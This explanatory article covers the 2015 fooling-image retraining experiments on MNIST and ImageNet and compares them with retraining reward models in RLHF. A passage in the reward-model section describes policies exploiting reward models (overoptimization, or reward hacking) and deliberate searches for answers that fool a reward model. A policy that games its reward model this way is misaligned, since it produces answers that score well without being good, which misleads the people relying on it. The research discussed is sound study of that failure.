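# Retraining image classifiers on the images that fool them, compared with refreshing reward models

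## What is a fooling image, and what is the idea behind retraining on it?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A fooling image is a picture that a classifier assigns to one of those classes with high confidence, although people do not recognize it as anything in particular. White static that a classifier labels "lion" with 99.99% confidence is an example. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) named these images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. To try to fix the problem, they collected images that fooled a network, trained a new network to put those images in a class of their own, and then searched for images that would fool the new one.

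Developers of language models use a similar repair. They train a language model to earn high scores from a second, learned model, called a reward model, and the language model can drift toward answers that score well without being good. One remedy is to collect new human judgments and retrain the reward model on them. How much we can learn about this remedy from the image experiments depends on how similar the two cases are.

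### What a classifier outputs

Most of the image experiments use one of two labeled datasets, MNIST or ImageNet. MNIST has 60,000 grayscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. The usual 2012 version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, including starfish, baseballs and many breeds of dog.

A classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and computes one score for each class. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A final step, softmax, turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the probability of class $i$ is

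$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_n}}.$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and bird, and computes the scores 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which total 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for bird, which are the classifier's confidence in each class.

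Softmax divides by the total, so the outputs sum to one for any image. The example has no output for "nothing", so cat, dog and bird must share the full 100% even when the image shows none of them. Suppose a patch of static gets the scores −3, −8 and −9. All three are lower than any score the cat photograph received, yet softmax gives cat 99.1%, because only the gaps between scores matter and the gaps here are wide. Bendale and Boult (2015), who proposed a replacement for softmax in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, suspect that many fooling images gain confidence for one class partly by lowering the scores of the others.

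The sum-to-one rule does not by itself force high confidence, though. A classifier could respond to static with 33.3% for each of three classes, or 0.1% for each of a thousand, and a user could then reject any image whose top class fell below some threshold. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) say they would prefer such a nearly even spread for a meaningless input. But when they fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network and counted an error whenever any digit got more than 50%, the error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. They then replaced softmax with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, which could all be near zero at once, and the error rate fell only to 68%. So the sum-to-one rule accounts for part of the problem, and the rest must come from the scores themselves.

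On ordinary photographs, a classifier's confidence tends to be higher when its label is right. Nguyen and colleagues ran their ImageNet network on 50,000 photographs it had not trained on, and the median confidence was 86.7% when the top label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. Their more successful kind of fooling image had a median confidence of 88.1%. A threshold strict enough to reject most of those images would also reject a large share of the photographs the network labels correctly.

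### Fooling images and adversarial examples

Fooling images are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are natural inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In a standard example, a network labels a photograph of a lion "library" after changes too small for a person to see. To a person, the photograph still shows a lion, whereas a fooling image looks like static, stripes, or a blank square with a few specks.

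The specks come from a real case in *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025), which describes a search that starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, and keeps the change only if the classifier's confidence in a target class goes up. Gupta and colleagues ran it for 50,000 steps per class against ViT-B/16, a classifier with a newer design than the network Nguyen and colleagues used for photographs. The median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes reached 99.6%, with under 4% of the image altered. Fooling images are therefore not limited to the networks of 2014. Gupta and colleagues consider them in some respects a worse failure than adversarial examples, because an adversarial example at least starts as a picture of something.

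Adversarial examples and fooling images differ in how they can be labeled for retraining. An adversarial example keeps its correct label. An altered image of a lion still shows a lion, so a developer can add it to the training set with that label. No person has to look at it, because what Goodfellow and colleagues call a "heuristic labeler" copies the label from the nearby original. A fooling image has no original to copy from, and every label on the classifier's list is wrong for it. To train on it as a labeled example, a developer must first add a label. This is usually a reject class, an extra output number *n* + 1 for images that belong to none of the *n* original classes. The idea is older than the term "fooling image", and Goodfellow and colleagues call an extra output of this kind the traditional approach to meaningless inputs.

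The boundary between "none of these" and a real class is not always clear. Some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues produced look like their target once a viewer knows what it is. Their "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. A person who had not heard the word "baseball" would probably not think of it, which is why the image counts as fooling, but the label "none of these" is more debatable for this image than for static.

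The reject class also has to cover much more than any ordinary class. Digits and dogs each have a characteristic look, but the reject class includes everything else that a grid of pixels can show. Bendale and Boult object to relying on an "other" class because, although a developer can fill it with known examples of uninteresting things, nobody can train on every possible unknown. The objection is sound, but it doesn't settle whether a network must be trained on every unknown or could learn, from a few thousand examples, some property that most fooling images share.

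### The retraining idea

The procedure that tests this is a loop:

1. Train a classifier on the *n* original classes and search for images that fool it.
2. Add those images to the training set under the label *n* + 1, "none of these".
3. Train a new network on the enlarged set.
4. Search again, this time against the new network.

The images found by the new search are also added to class *n* + 1, and the loop can repeat for any number of rounds. One extra class is enough because an image that fools any of the networks belongs to none of the original classes. Nguyen and colleagues searched by artificial evolution, making random changes to images and keeping those that scored higher, but the loop would work with any search method.

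Retraining would succeed if the re-attack, the new search in step 4, found no images that the new network assigns to a real class with high confidence, given at least as much effort as before. The network would also have to classify ordinary images about as well as it did before, because a network that put every image in the reject class would resist any re-attack but be useless. Retraining could also partly succeed. For example, a search that once reached 99% confidence might now reach only 60%, or might need ten times as many attempts to reach 99%.

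When a developer runs the old fooling images through the retrained network, nearly all of them may land in the reject class. Training on labeled pictures normally achieves this, so the result doesn't show whether new images can still fool the network. The old images are a fixed set, chosen for the previous network's mistakes. A re-attack tries new images on the retrained network and uses its outputs to search for mistakes it still makes.

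The two tests can give very different results. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. They could then fool it again by nudging the noise slightly in the direction that raised the network's confidence in a class. *Adversarial Policies (2019)* reports the same pattern in simulated robotics games. The researchers trained one player to make another, fixed player fail, then trained the losing player further against that opponent. The extra training protected it from that particular opponent, but when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new opponent that beat it by a different method, physically getting in its way. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, repeated attacks kept working on digits but became much harder on photographs.

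### Reward models and the policies trained on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model when nobody can write down a formula for a good output. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as an important tool for deploying recent machine learning systems. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for the kind of answer people preferred. The model developers want to improve, usually a language model, is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback (2022)* applies this method to the InstructGPT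 models.

The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment. Raising its score improves true quality at first, but eventually the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where the training data is too narrow for the intended use, because in overoptimization the policy has been optimized too far against an outside signal. Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies against the smaller models, and found that the gold reward rose at first and later declined. They plotted it against the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's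 output distribution has moved from its starting point. The KL divergence averages, over the answers the policy now gives, the logarithm of how much likelier each has become, so it is zero for an unchanged policy. A policy that always gives an answer it used to give one time in a hundred has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to this divergence from the reward, as the InstructGPT team did, to keep the policy close to its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization (2026)* describes the problem similarly, as raising the learned score as far as possible within a fixed limit on KL divergence when the true reward can't be observed.

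Training a policy with reinforcement learning resembles searching for fooling images. The image search alters pixels and keeps the changes that raise a classifier's confidence. Reinforcement learning alters the policy and reinforces the answers that raise the reward model's score. Each process optimizes against a learned model, and unless a person steps in, an input that the model rates too highly counts as a success. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems (2023)*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes the strong claim that exploiting the reward model is part of the policy's training objective. The policy can do this without intending to. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and attributed most of the decline to answers moving outside the range on which the reward model had trained. In their example, if longer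 answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Some researchers deliberately search for answers that fool a reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models (2025)* uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to produce answers that are poor, unlike the reward model's training data, and highly scored. This is about as close to a fooling-image search as text allows. An ordinary RLHF policy is less similar because it starts from a language model that already writes sensible answers, and a KL penalty often keeps it near that start, whereas an image search may start from static or a black square. Early RLHF training also usually improves the answers, while a search for fooling images has no such useful phase. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose along with the learned score before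 the two diverged.

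## How was the 2015 retraining experiment run?

Nguyen and colleagues, who presented their work at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2015, ran the retraining loop on two networks, one for digits and one for photographs. Both came from Caffe, a free software package, and differed slightly from the published designs. The digit network, LeNet, mislabeled 0.94% of 10,000 MNIST digits it had not trained on. The photograph network was AlexNet, a 2012 design. Its most confident label was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs (its top-1 error). Better ImageNet networks existed in 2014, but the team wanted one that was widely known and easy to obtain, and they expected newer networks to give similar results.

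### The search algorithm

Most evolutionary algorithms look for the one candidate that scores highest. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an alternative called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate found so far in each of many categories. In their example, an engineer wants the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. For fooling images, the categories are the classifier's classes and the score is the classifier's confidence. A run goes as follows:

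1. Generate a batch of random images and run them through the classifier. For each class, keep the image with the highest confidence as that class's champion.
2. Pick a champion at random and make a randomly altered copy.
3. Run the copy through the classifier, which gives a confidence for every class.
4. Compare each confidence with that of the class's current champion. Wherever the copy scores higher, it replaces the champion.
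5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The copy can become the champion for any class, not just its parent's. Suppose the champion for "3" produces a copy that the network labels "8" with 40% confidence, while the current champion for "8" scores 30%. The copy becomes the new champion for "8", and later copies of it may improve further. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching and argue that it can make one shared search more effective than a separate search for each class. It seems to have mattered little for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues report, without publishing the data, that searching for one class at a time gave the same results, and they used MAP-Elites because it needed less computation. Shared ancestry did make some images look alike, though. In one run, this happened with the champions for three kinds of lizard and with those for three kinds of toy dog.

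The search uses only the classifier's output confidences, not its weights, so the same code can attack any classifier, including a retrained one.

Evolutionary algorithms usually produce new candidates in batches called generations. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the ImageNet searches, they listed the original population size as 400. At 400 new images per generation, a search of 5,000 generations tests 2 million images, or 2,000 for each of the 1,000 classes.

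### Direct and indirect encodings

Step 2 alters an image at random, and how it does this depends on how the program stores the image. Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of storing it.

The direct encoding stores every pixel value as a separate number. A digit image has 784 numbers, one per pixel. An ImageNet image has 196,608, because it is 256 by 256 pixels with three color values each (hue, saturation and brightness). The numbers start as random values between 0 and 255, so the first images look like random noise. The program alters an image by giving each number a 10% chance of changing, and it halves that chance every 1,000 generations. It makes the changes with polynomial mutation, a standard operator that produces small changes more often than large ones, with its strength set to 15.

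On digits the search lasted 200 generations, so the mutation rate never dropped and each copy differed from its parent in about 78 numbers. The direct search on ImageNet lasted 20,000 generations. If the rate halved as described, from generation 15,000 onward a copy differed from its parent in fewer than one number on average, so most of the late search tested exact duplicates. This matters when judging the direct encoding's poor results on photographs.

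The indirect encoding stores a small network that draws the image, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The program gives the CPPN the coordinates of each pixel in turn, and the CPPN returns that pixel's gray value or its three color values. Each node in the CPPN adds up its weighted inputs and applies a sine, sigmoid, Gaussian (bell curve) or linear function to the sum. The choice of function gives the picture its regularities. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) explain in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a Gaussian of the horizontal position makes a symmetric picture because it has the same value on the left and right, while a sine makes a repeating pattern.

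Here is a small CPPN with two hidden nodes (nodes between the inputs and the output). Let *x* run from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and *y* from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top. One node computes a Gaussian of *x*, the other a sine of *y*, and a sigmoid turns their weighted sum into a brightness between 0 and 1:

$$A = e^{-(3x)^2}, \qquad B = \sin(2\pi y), \qquad \text{brightness} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6A + 2B - 4)}}.$$

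At the point *x* = 0, *y* = 0.25, both *A* and *B* equal 1. The weighted sum is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4, the brightness is 0.982, and on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white) the pixel is 250. The same calculation at other points gives these gray values:

| | *x* = −1 | *x* = −0.5 | *x* = 0 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 128 | 1 | 1 |
| *y* = 0.25 | 30 | 52 | 250 | 52 | 30 |
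| *y* = −0.25 | 1 | 1 | 128 | 1 | 1 |
| *y* = −0.75 | 30 | 52 | 250 | 52 | 30 |

The picture is a vertical bar that brightens and dims twice from top to bottom. Five numbers describe it (3, 2π, 6, 2 and −4), whether it has 784 pixels or 65,536. Changing one of them changes the whole picture. If the 3 becomes a 1, the bar spreads sideways, and the edge pixels in the bright rows brighten from 30 to 141. In the direct encoding, changing one number changes only one value of one pixel, so widening a bar would take hundreds of changes that happened to fit together by chance.

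Evolution also changes the structure of a CPPN, usually through an algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies). *CPPN2GAN* (2020) says that NEAT starts with a population of simple networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Nguyen and colleagues also began with no hidden nodes and let evolution add them, along with new connections, weights and functions. The first pictures are therefore very plain, and later ones build on them. Kumar and colleagues point out that a node added after a symmetric one can inherit its symmetry, so a picture can gain detail without losing its overall layout. Their CPPNs also take each pixel's distance from the center as an input, whereas the 2015 paper lists only *x* and *y*.

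Nguyen and colleagues say they had hoped this encoding would produce recognizable images, and they had reason to expect it. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve CPPN images by picking the ones they like, people had produced images that they named after real objects. When the team ran some of these through an ImageNet network, its top label was often related to the name. The encoding could therefore produce recognizable images, but the search reached high confidence without them.

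*Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (2019) attributes the characteristic look of CPPN images to the smooth functions inside the networks. Neighboring pixels tend to get similar colors, so the images lack fine detail. Photographs have much more fine detail than a pen stroke on a plain background.

### Gradient ascent

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images with gradient ascent instead of evolution. Gradient ascent uses the network's weights to calculate how the network's confidence in a chosen class would change if each pixel value rose slightly. It then adjusts all the pixels by a small step to raise that confidence, and repeats. The team started from the average ImageNet image plus a trace of random noise, and continued until confidence reached 99.99%. They show images for 20 classes, and most of the images are unrecognizable. When they also moved the pixel values toward the average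 image at every step, the images became somewhat more recognizable and average confidence fell to 98.6%.

The retraining experiment did not use gradient ascent. Gradient ascent is a more direct attack than evolution because it uses the network's weights to calculate which way to change each pixel, while evolution tries random changes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a retrained network would have resisted an attacker with access to its weights.

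### Fooling rates before retraining

LeNet was easy to fool. With the direct encoding, every run took under 50 generations to find an image for each digit that LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPN images reached the same level after a few generations, and by generation 200 the median confidence with either encoding was 99.99%. CPPN images labeled "1" tended to contain vertical bars, like the one in the example above, and those labeled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The team saw similar patterns in 50 other runs. The search was apparently finding marks that distinguish one digit from the other nine, without producing the rest of the digit.

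The encoding made a large difference on AlexNet. Each figure below is the median confidence at the end of the search, and the ImageNet figures come from five runs across all 1,000 classes.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

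For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on real validation photographs was 60.3% overall and 86.7% on those it labeled correctly. The direct encoding did much worse than the CPPN encoding, although its 21.59% was more than 200 times the confidence an even spread over the classes would give. It also produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes.

Later experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that static can fool photograph classifiers and that the 2015 search simply stopped too early. With the original settings, they got medians close to the 2015 ones on AlexNet, 25.89% for direct encoding and 90.81% for CPPN images. When they raised the direct search from 8,000 images tested per class to 50,000, its median rose to 99.91%. On ViT-B/16, static did better than CPPN images even at the original settings, with 95.08% against 79.48%. CPPN images fooled ResNet-50, a network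 from 2015, less easily than AlexNet, with a median of 51.62%. How easily a search succeeds therefore depends a lot on the network and on how the search is run.

Even with CPPN images, AlexNet was hard to fool for some classes, most noticeably the many breeds of dog and cat. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible reasons. ImageNet has many pictures of dogs and cats, so the network may have learned them more thoroughly. Softmax may also limit the scores, because an image that looks vaguely like a Japanese spaniel also looks like a Blenheim spaniel, and the two classes have to share the confidence. Lehman, Risi and Clune had the same difficulty evolving three-dimensional objects in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*. They added broader categories to the search, such as dogs in general, and scored each by the summed confidence of the specific classes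 inside it. That fix assumes softmax is at least partly responsible, though it doesn't rule out the first explanation.

### The loop and its budgets

For the retraining test, the team used only CPPN images and repeated the search at the same length against each new network. In pseudocode, with *n* original classes and *K* networks in total:

```
D = original training set, labels 1 to n
N[1] = network trained on D

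for i = 1 to K:
    run the CPPN search against N[i] many times
    from each run, save one image per class from the first
        generation and one per class from the last
    record the median confidence of the final images
    if i = K: stop
    pick m of the saved images at random
    add them to D with the label n+1
    N[i+1] = new network trained on D
```

*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives most of the settings needed to fill this in:

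| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in total (*K*) | 15 | 2 |
| Generations per search | 200 | 5,000 |
| Images saved per run | 20 | 2,000 |
| Added in the first round | 6,000 for training, 1,000 for validation | 9,000 for training, 2,000 for validation |
| Added in each later round | 1,000 for training, 100 for validation | No later round |
| Images per training step | 64 | 256 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |

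The team retrained fourteen times on MNIST, which gave fifteen networks including the original. The first 6,000 fooling images came from 300 runs and made the reject class about as large as an ordinary digit class. By the fifteenth network, the reject class held 19,000 of the 79,000 training images. On ImageNet, where an ordinary class has about 1,300 training images, the team deliberately made the reject class about seven times as large from the start. They report that retraining did not prevent fooling without this imbalance. The reject class was still under 1% of the ImageNet training set, compared with almost a quarter of the final MNIST training set.

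The team took half of the saved images from the first generation of evolution so that the reject class would represent different types of images. These early images are simple patterns from CPPNs with few or no hidden nodes, and many of them probably didn't fool a classifier very well. A network trained on this mixture has to reject both simple and highly evolved CPPN patterns, which may lead it to learn what CPPN images have in common. Only about 4,500 of the 9,000 ImageNet examples therefore came from a full evolutionary search.

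Every image drawn from a search went into class *n* + 1 automatically, on the assumption that an evolved image never shows a real member of a class. Nobody checked the labels, so a round needed no human work and was easy to repeat. The assumption holds for most of the images, but some do resemble their target classes. In a user study of evolved 3D objects, Lehman and colleagues found a link between a classifier's confidence and how recognizable the objects were to people. If the same holds for flat images, some of the highest-scoring images in class *n* + 1 were also among those that least belonged there.

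The same encoding, CPPN, produced both the training examples for the reject class and the images in the re-attack, which limits what the test can measure. A network could pass by learning to recognize the smooth, regular look of CPPN images and still classify static or images made by gradient ascent with high confidence.

Each training set included all the images from earlier rounds. The fifth MNIST network, for example, trained on the original digits and on fooling images from searches against networks one to four. Keeping the old images helps prevent a network from relearning an old mistake. However, the newest failures are always a small part of the reject class. By the last round, the class contained 1,000 new images and 18,000 older ones, which had fooled networks that were no longer in use.

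All the networks were trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. The momentum was 0.9 and the weight decay was 0.0005. For MNIST, the learning rate declined gradually and was $0.01 \times (1 + 0.0001t)^{-0.75}$ after *t* steps. The supplement gives no stopping point for the MNIST networks, so anyone rebuilding the experiment has to choose one. On ImageNet, the rate fell by a factor of ten every 100,000 steps, and training stopped after 450,000 steps (about 88 passes through the data).

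The ImageNet half of the experiment took far more computing time than the MNIST half. According to the notes with *Fooling Code*, the software the team released, an MNIST search took about five minutes on a four-core computer, so 300 runs would take about a day. One ImageNet search took about four days on 128 processor cores, and training the second AlexNet took another ten days on a graphics card. This is probably why the ImageNet network got one round of retraining and the MNIST network got fourteen. The search is much faster on newer hardware. Gupta and colleagues repeated the CPPN search against AlexNet in under three hours on Nvidia H200 chips. For experiments that need only the images, PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fooling* includes a download link for ten runs of 1,000 CPPN images each.

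## What did fifteen rounds on digits and one round on photographs find?

Retraining did not protect the digit network. Every retrained version rejected almost all of the old fooling images, but a new search always found more. Twelve of the fourteen retrained versions classified the new images with a median confidence above 97%. On photographs, one round of retraining cut median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns*, a Cornell University news release (Steele, 2015), reported the two results together as "some improvement" and added that the retrained networks often still failed. That is fair as an average, but it omits the large difference between the two results.

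### Fifteen networks on digits

The table below comes from *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, except for the sixth column, which is calculated from the others. Each row describes one network. The error columns give the share of validation images that the network mislabeled, first with fooling images included and then for the 10,000 real digits alone. The last column gives the network's median confidence in the images evolved to fool it, across 30 searches that each produced ten final images.

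| Network | Training images | Validation images | Error, all images | Error, digits only | Old fooling images missed | Median confidence of new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.94% | – | 99.99% |
| 2 | 66,000 | 11,000 | 1.02% | 0.87% | 25 of 1,000 | 97.42% |
| 3 | 67,000 | 11,100 | 0.92% | 0.87% | 15 of 1,100 | 99.83% |
| 4 | 68,000 | 11,200 | 0.89% | 0.83% | 17 of 1,200 | 72.52% |
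| 5 | 69,000 | 11,300 | 0.90% | 0.96% | 6 of 1,300 | 97.55% |
| 6 | 70,000 | 11,400 | 0.89% | 0.99% | 2 of 1,400 | 99.68% |
| 7 | 71,000 | 11,500 | 0.86% | 0.98% | 1 of 1,500 | 76.13% |
| 8 | 72,000 | 11,600 | 0.91% | 1.01% | 5 of 1,600 | 99.96% |
| 9 | 73,000 | 11,700 | 0.90% | 0.86% | 19 of 1,700 | 99.51% |
| 10 | 74,000 | 11,800 | 0.84% | 0.94% | 5 of 1,800 | 99.48% |
| 11 | 75,000 | 11,900 | 0.80% | 0.93% | 2 of 1,900 | 98.62% |
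| 12 | 76,000 | 12,000 | 0.82% | 0.98% | 0 of 2,000 | 99.97% |
| 13 | 77,000 | 12,100 | 0.75% | 0.90% | 1 of 2,100 | 99.93% |
| 14 | 78,000 | 12,200 | 0.80% | 0.96% | 2 of 2,200 | 99.15% |
| 15 | 79,000 | 12,300 | 0.79% | 0.95% | 2 of 2,300 | 99.15% |

The sixth column measures how well each network had learned to recognize fooling images from earlier searches. Network 15's validation set had 10,000 digits and 2,300 of these fooling images, which the team had kept out of training. The network mislabeled 0.79% of the whole set, or about 97 images, and 0.95% of the digits, or 95. It must therefore have taken about 2 of the fooling images for digits. Network 2, which had trained on only one batch of fooling images, took about 25 of 1,000 for digits. The published percentages are rounded, so these counts could be off by about one image.

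By this measure retraining worked, and accuracy barely changed, with network 1 getting 94 digits wrong and network 15 getting 95 wrong. But the medians for new fooling images, in the last column, show no downward trend, and from network 8 onward they never fell below 98.6%. Network 12 has the best record on old fooling images, with at most one miss in 2,000, but it also has the highest median for new ones of any retrained network, 99.97%. A developer who tested it only on the old images would have wrongly concluded that retraining had solved the problem.

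This is more surprising given the size of the reject class, which held 24% of the training images by network 15. A network that based its output only on the class frequencies in training, whatever the picture, would give the reject class a probability of 24%. Yet network 15's median confidence that a new image was a particular digit was 99.15%, which left less than 1% for the reject class and the other nine digits combined.

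The medians for networks 4 and 7 are much lower, at 72.52% and 76.13%. If the team had stopped at network 4, the results might have looked like slow progress. But network 5 trained on everything network 4 had seen, plus 1,000 images from the search against network 4, and the median rose back to 97.55%. Luck in training could plausibly explain the dips. The number of old images missed also varies, from 1 for network 7 to 19 for network 9, although network 9 had more examples to learn from. Because the team trained only one network per round, the 30 searches show how much results vary against a given network, but not between networks trained on the same images.

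A median also gives little information about the highest-scoring images. The median for network 2 was 97.42%, but Nguyen and colleagues report that many of its new fooling images reached 99.99%.

Retraining could have slowed the search without changing these figures, which would have been a partial success. The original network gave CPPN images 99.99% confidence after only a few of the 200 generations. If fooling a retrained network had taken 100 generations instead of five, the final median could have been the same. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how quickly the later searches succeeded. Such a slowdown would not have been much of a defense, though, because a full search took only about five minutes.

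### One round on photographs

The drop in median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7% on ImageNet fooling images is too large to be chance variation between images (p < 0.0001). The new median is also far below the original network's 86.7% on photographs that it labeled correctly. If the retrained network was similarly confident on photographs, a confidence threshold could now reject most of these fooling images and still accept most correctly labeled photographs.

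Nguyen and colleagues also tried a defense that needed no retraining, but it lowered the median confidence much less than retraining did. They averaged the confidences of three networks (AlexNet, a close variant called CaffeNet, and GoogLeNet, a 2014 design) and evolved images to raise that average. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, and images for 231 of the 1,000 classes had at least 90% confidence.

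Many attacks can still succeed when the median confidence is low. The static evolved against the original AlexNet also had a low median, yet it reached at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. Nguyen and colleagues do not say how many classes still had such images after retraining. That number matters for security because an attacker may need only one image that works.

Without the oversized reject class, retraining on photographs did not prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues report that making the class larger did not help on MNIST. They give no figures for either comparison, so it is hard to tell whether protection grows steadily with the size of the reject class or appears only above some size.

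At first sight, retraining also made the network better at its ordinary job. Its error rate was 41.0%, against 42.6% for the original. But the two networks had different tests, because the team had added 2,000 fooling images to the retrained network's validation set. On the original 50,000 photographs its error rate was still 42.6%, or about 21,300 mistakes. If it made no mistakes at all on the fooling images, its error rate on the enlarged set would be

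$$\frac{21{,}300 + 0}{50{,}000 + 2{,}000} = 40.96\%,$$

which rounds to 41.0%. The easy new images therefore account for the whole improvement. Nguyen and colleagues suspected as much, and reported the 42.6% figure as evidence. The same effect explains why the overall error on MNIST fell from 0.94% to 0.79% while the error on digits stayed about the same.

This calculation also shows that the retrained ImageNet network recognized nearly all of the old fooling images that the team had kept out of training. Even with the least favorable rounding, it missed at most about 70 of 2,000. So both kinds of network learned the old images well, and they differed only in the results of the new searches.

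To find out what the ImageNet network had learned, Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognizable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder, which were unlike anything it had trained on. It put 45 of them (64%) in the reject class. They conclude that the network had learned features common to CPPN images, not just the patterns that fooled the first network. That would help explain why the new search had such trouble, since it could only produce CPPN images.

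The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 75%, but the network clearly rejected many CPPN images of a new kind. A user may not want this, because the reject class is supposed to mean "none of these" and people could recognize the Picbreeder images. The retrained network seems to have learned a class closer to "drawn by a CPPN". This works well against an attacker who uses CPPNs, but it could also lead the network to reject a good drawing because of how someone made it.

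### Are photographs easier to protect?

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. This is plausible, because CPPN images and pen strokes on a plain background both lack the fine detail of photographs. The Picbreeder result is also consistent with this explanation.

The digit networks complicate this explanation, because they easily distinguished old CPPN images from digits. Network 15 got all but about 2 of 2,300 right. For the explanation to hold, the ImageNet network must have learned a property that nearly all CPPN images share, while the digit networks learned only the kinds of pattern they had already been trained on. The team could have checked this by testing the digit networks on CPPN images from an unrelated source, as they did with Picbreeder images for the ImageNet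 network, but they report no such test.

Before retraining, the search was also easier on digits, where it reached its goal almost at once. On ImageNet it used all 5,000 generations and reached a median confidence of only 88.1%. The same increase in difficulty might therefore have gone unnoticed on digits and ruined the search on photographs. A longer or different search might also have done better against the retrained ImageNet network. The 2015 direct encoding had struggled on photographs, but the simple pixel-by-pixel search that Gupta and colleagues designed consistently reached high confidence. A low median may therefore reflect a weak search as well as a strong network, although a retrained network could behave differently.

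ImageNet also had only one round. In the digit experiment, the medians for networks 4 and 7 dipped but rose again in the next round, so a single low number can be misleading. The drop on ImageNet was far larger than either dip and is unlikely to be just an accident of training. But a second round could have raised or lowered the number, and the team retrained only one network, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the result depends on the random starting weights.

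The biggest gap in the test is that the team reported re-attacking only with the encoding that had produced the training images, not with static or gradient ascent. Gradient ascent would have been an especially useful test because it can be very fast. Goodfellow and colleagues made fooling images by starting with random noise and taking a single step in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, an average of 75.3% of attempts produced an image that the network put in the chosen class, from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. An attacker who failed could try again with new noise. Their network had no reject class, so the result doesn't show how the retrained AlexNet would have done. But the images look like static, which AlexNet hadn't been trained to reject, because its reject class held only CPPN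 images.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the full fifteen-round experiment. Ding, Thakur and Li (2020) ran something close to a single round on CIFAR-10 in *AdvFoolGen*, with a very different kind of image. They trained a generator, a network that takes a photograph and random noise and redraws the photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. The results are visibly distorted but keep some of the original's colors and patterns. Ding and colleagues place them between adversarial examples and fooling images, and say that even people would find them hard to label consistently.

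They tried three ways of labeling these images for retraining. When they kept the label of the original photograph, or made a separate new class for each of the ten original classes, the classifier labeled only about 25% of test images correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell significantly. When they used a single eleventh class, the classifier recognized about 95% of the distorted test images. But it still gave one of the ten ordinary labels to between 27.3% and 58.1% of the generator's images, depending on the stage of the generator's training. On a set of photographs with 200 classes, the range was 43.1% to 57.2%.

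This looks more like the MNIST result than the ImageNet one, although the images are photographs. It also offers some support for Nguyen and colleagues' explanation. CPPN images stand out from photographs, but these images began as photographs and kept some of their appearance, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart as easily. Ding and colleagues found that images from different stages of the generator's training barely overlapped in the classifier's features, so learning one batch did little to prepare the classifier for the next.

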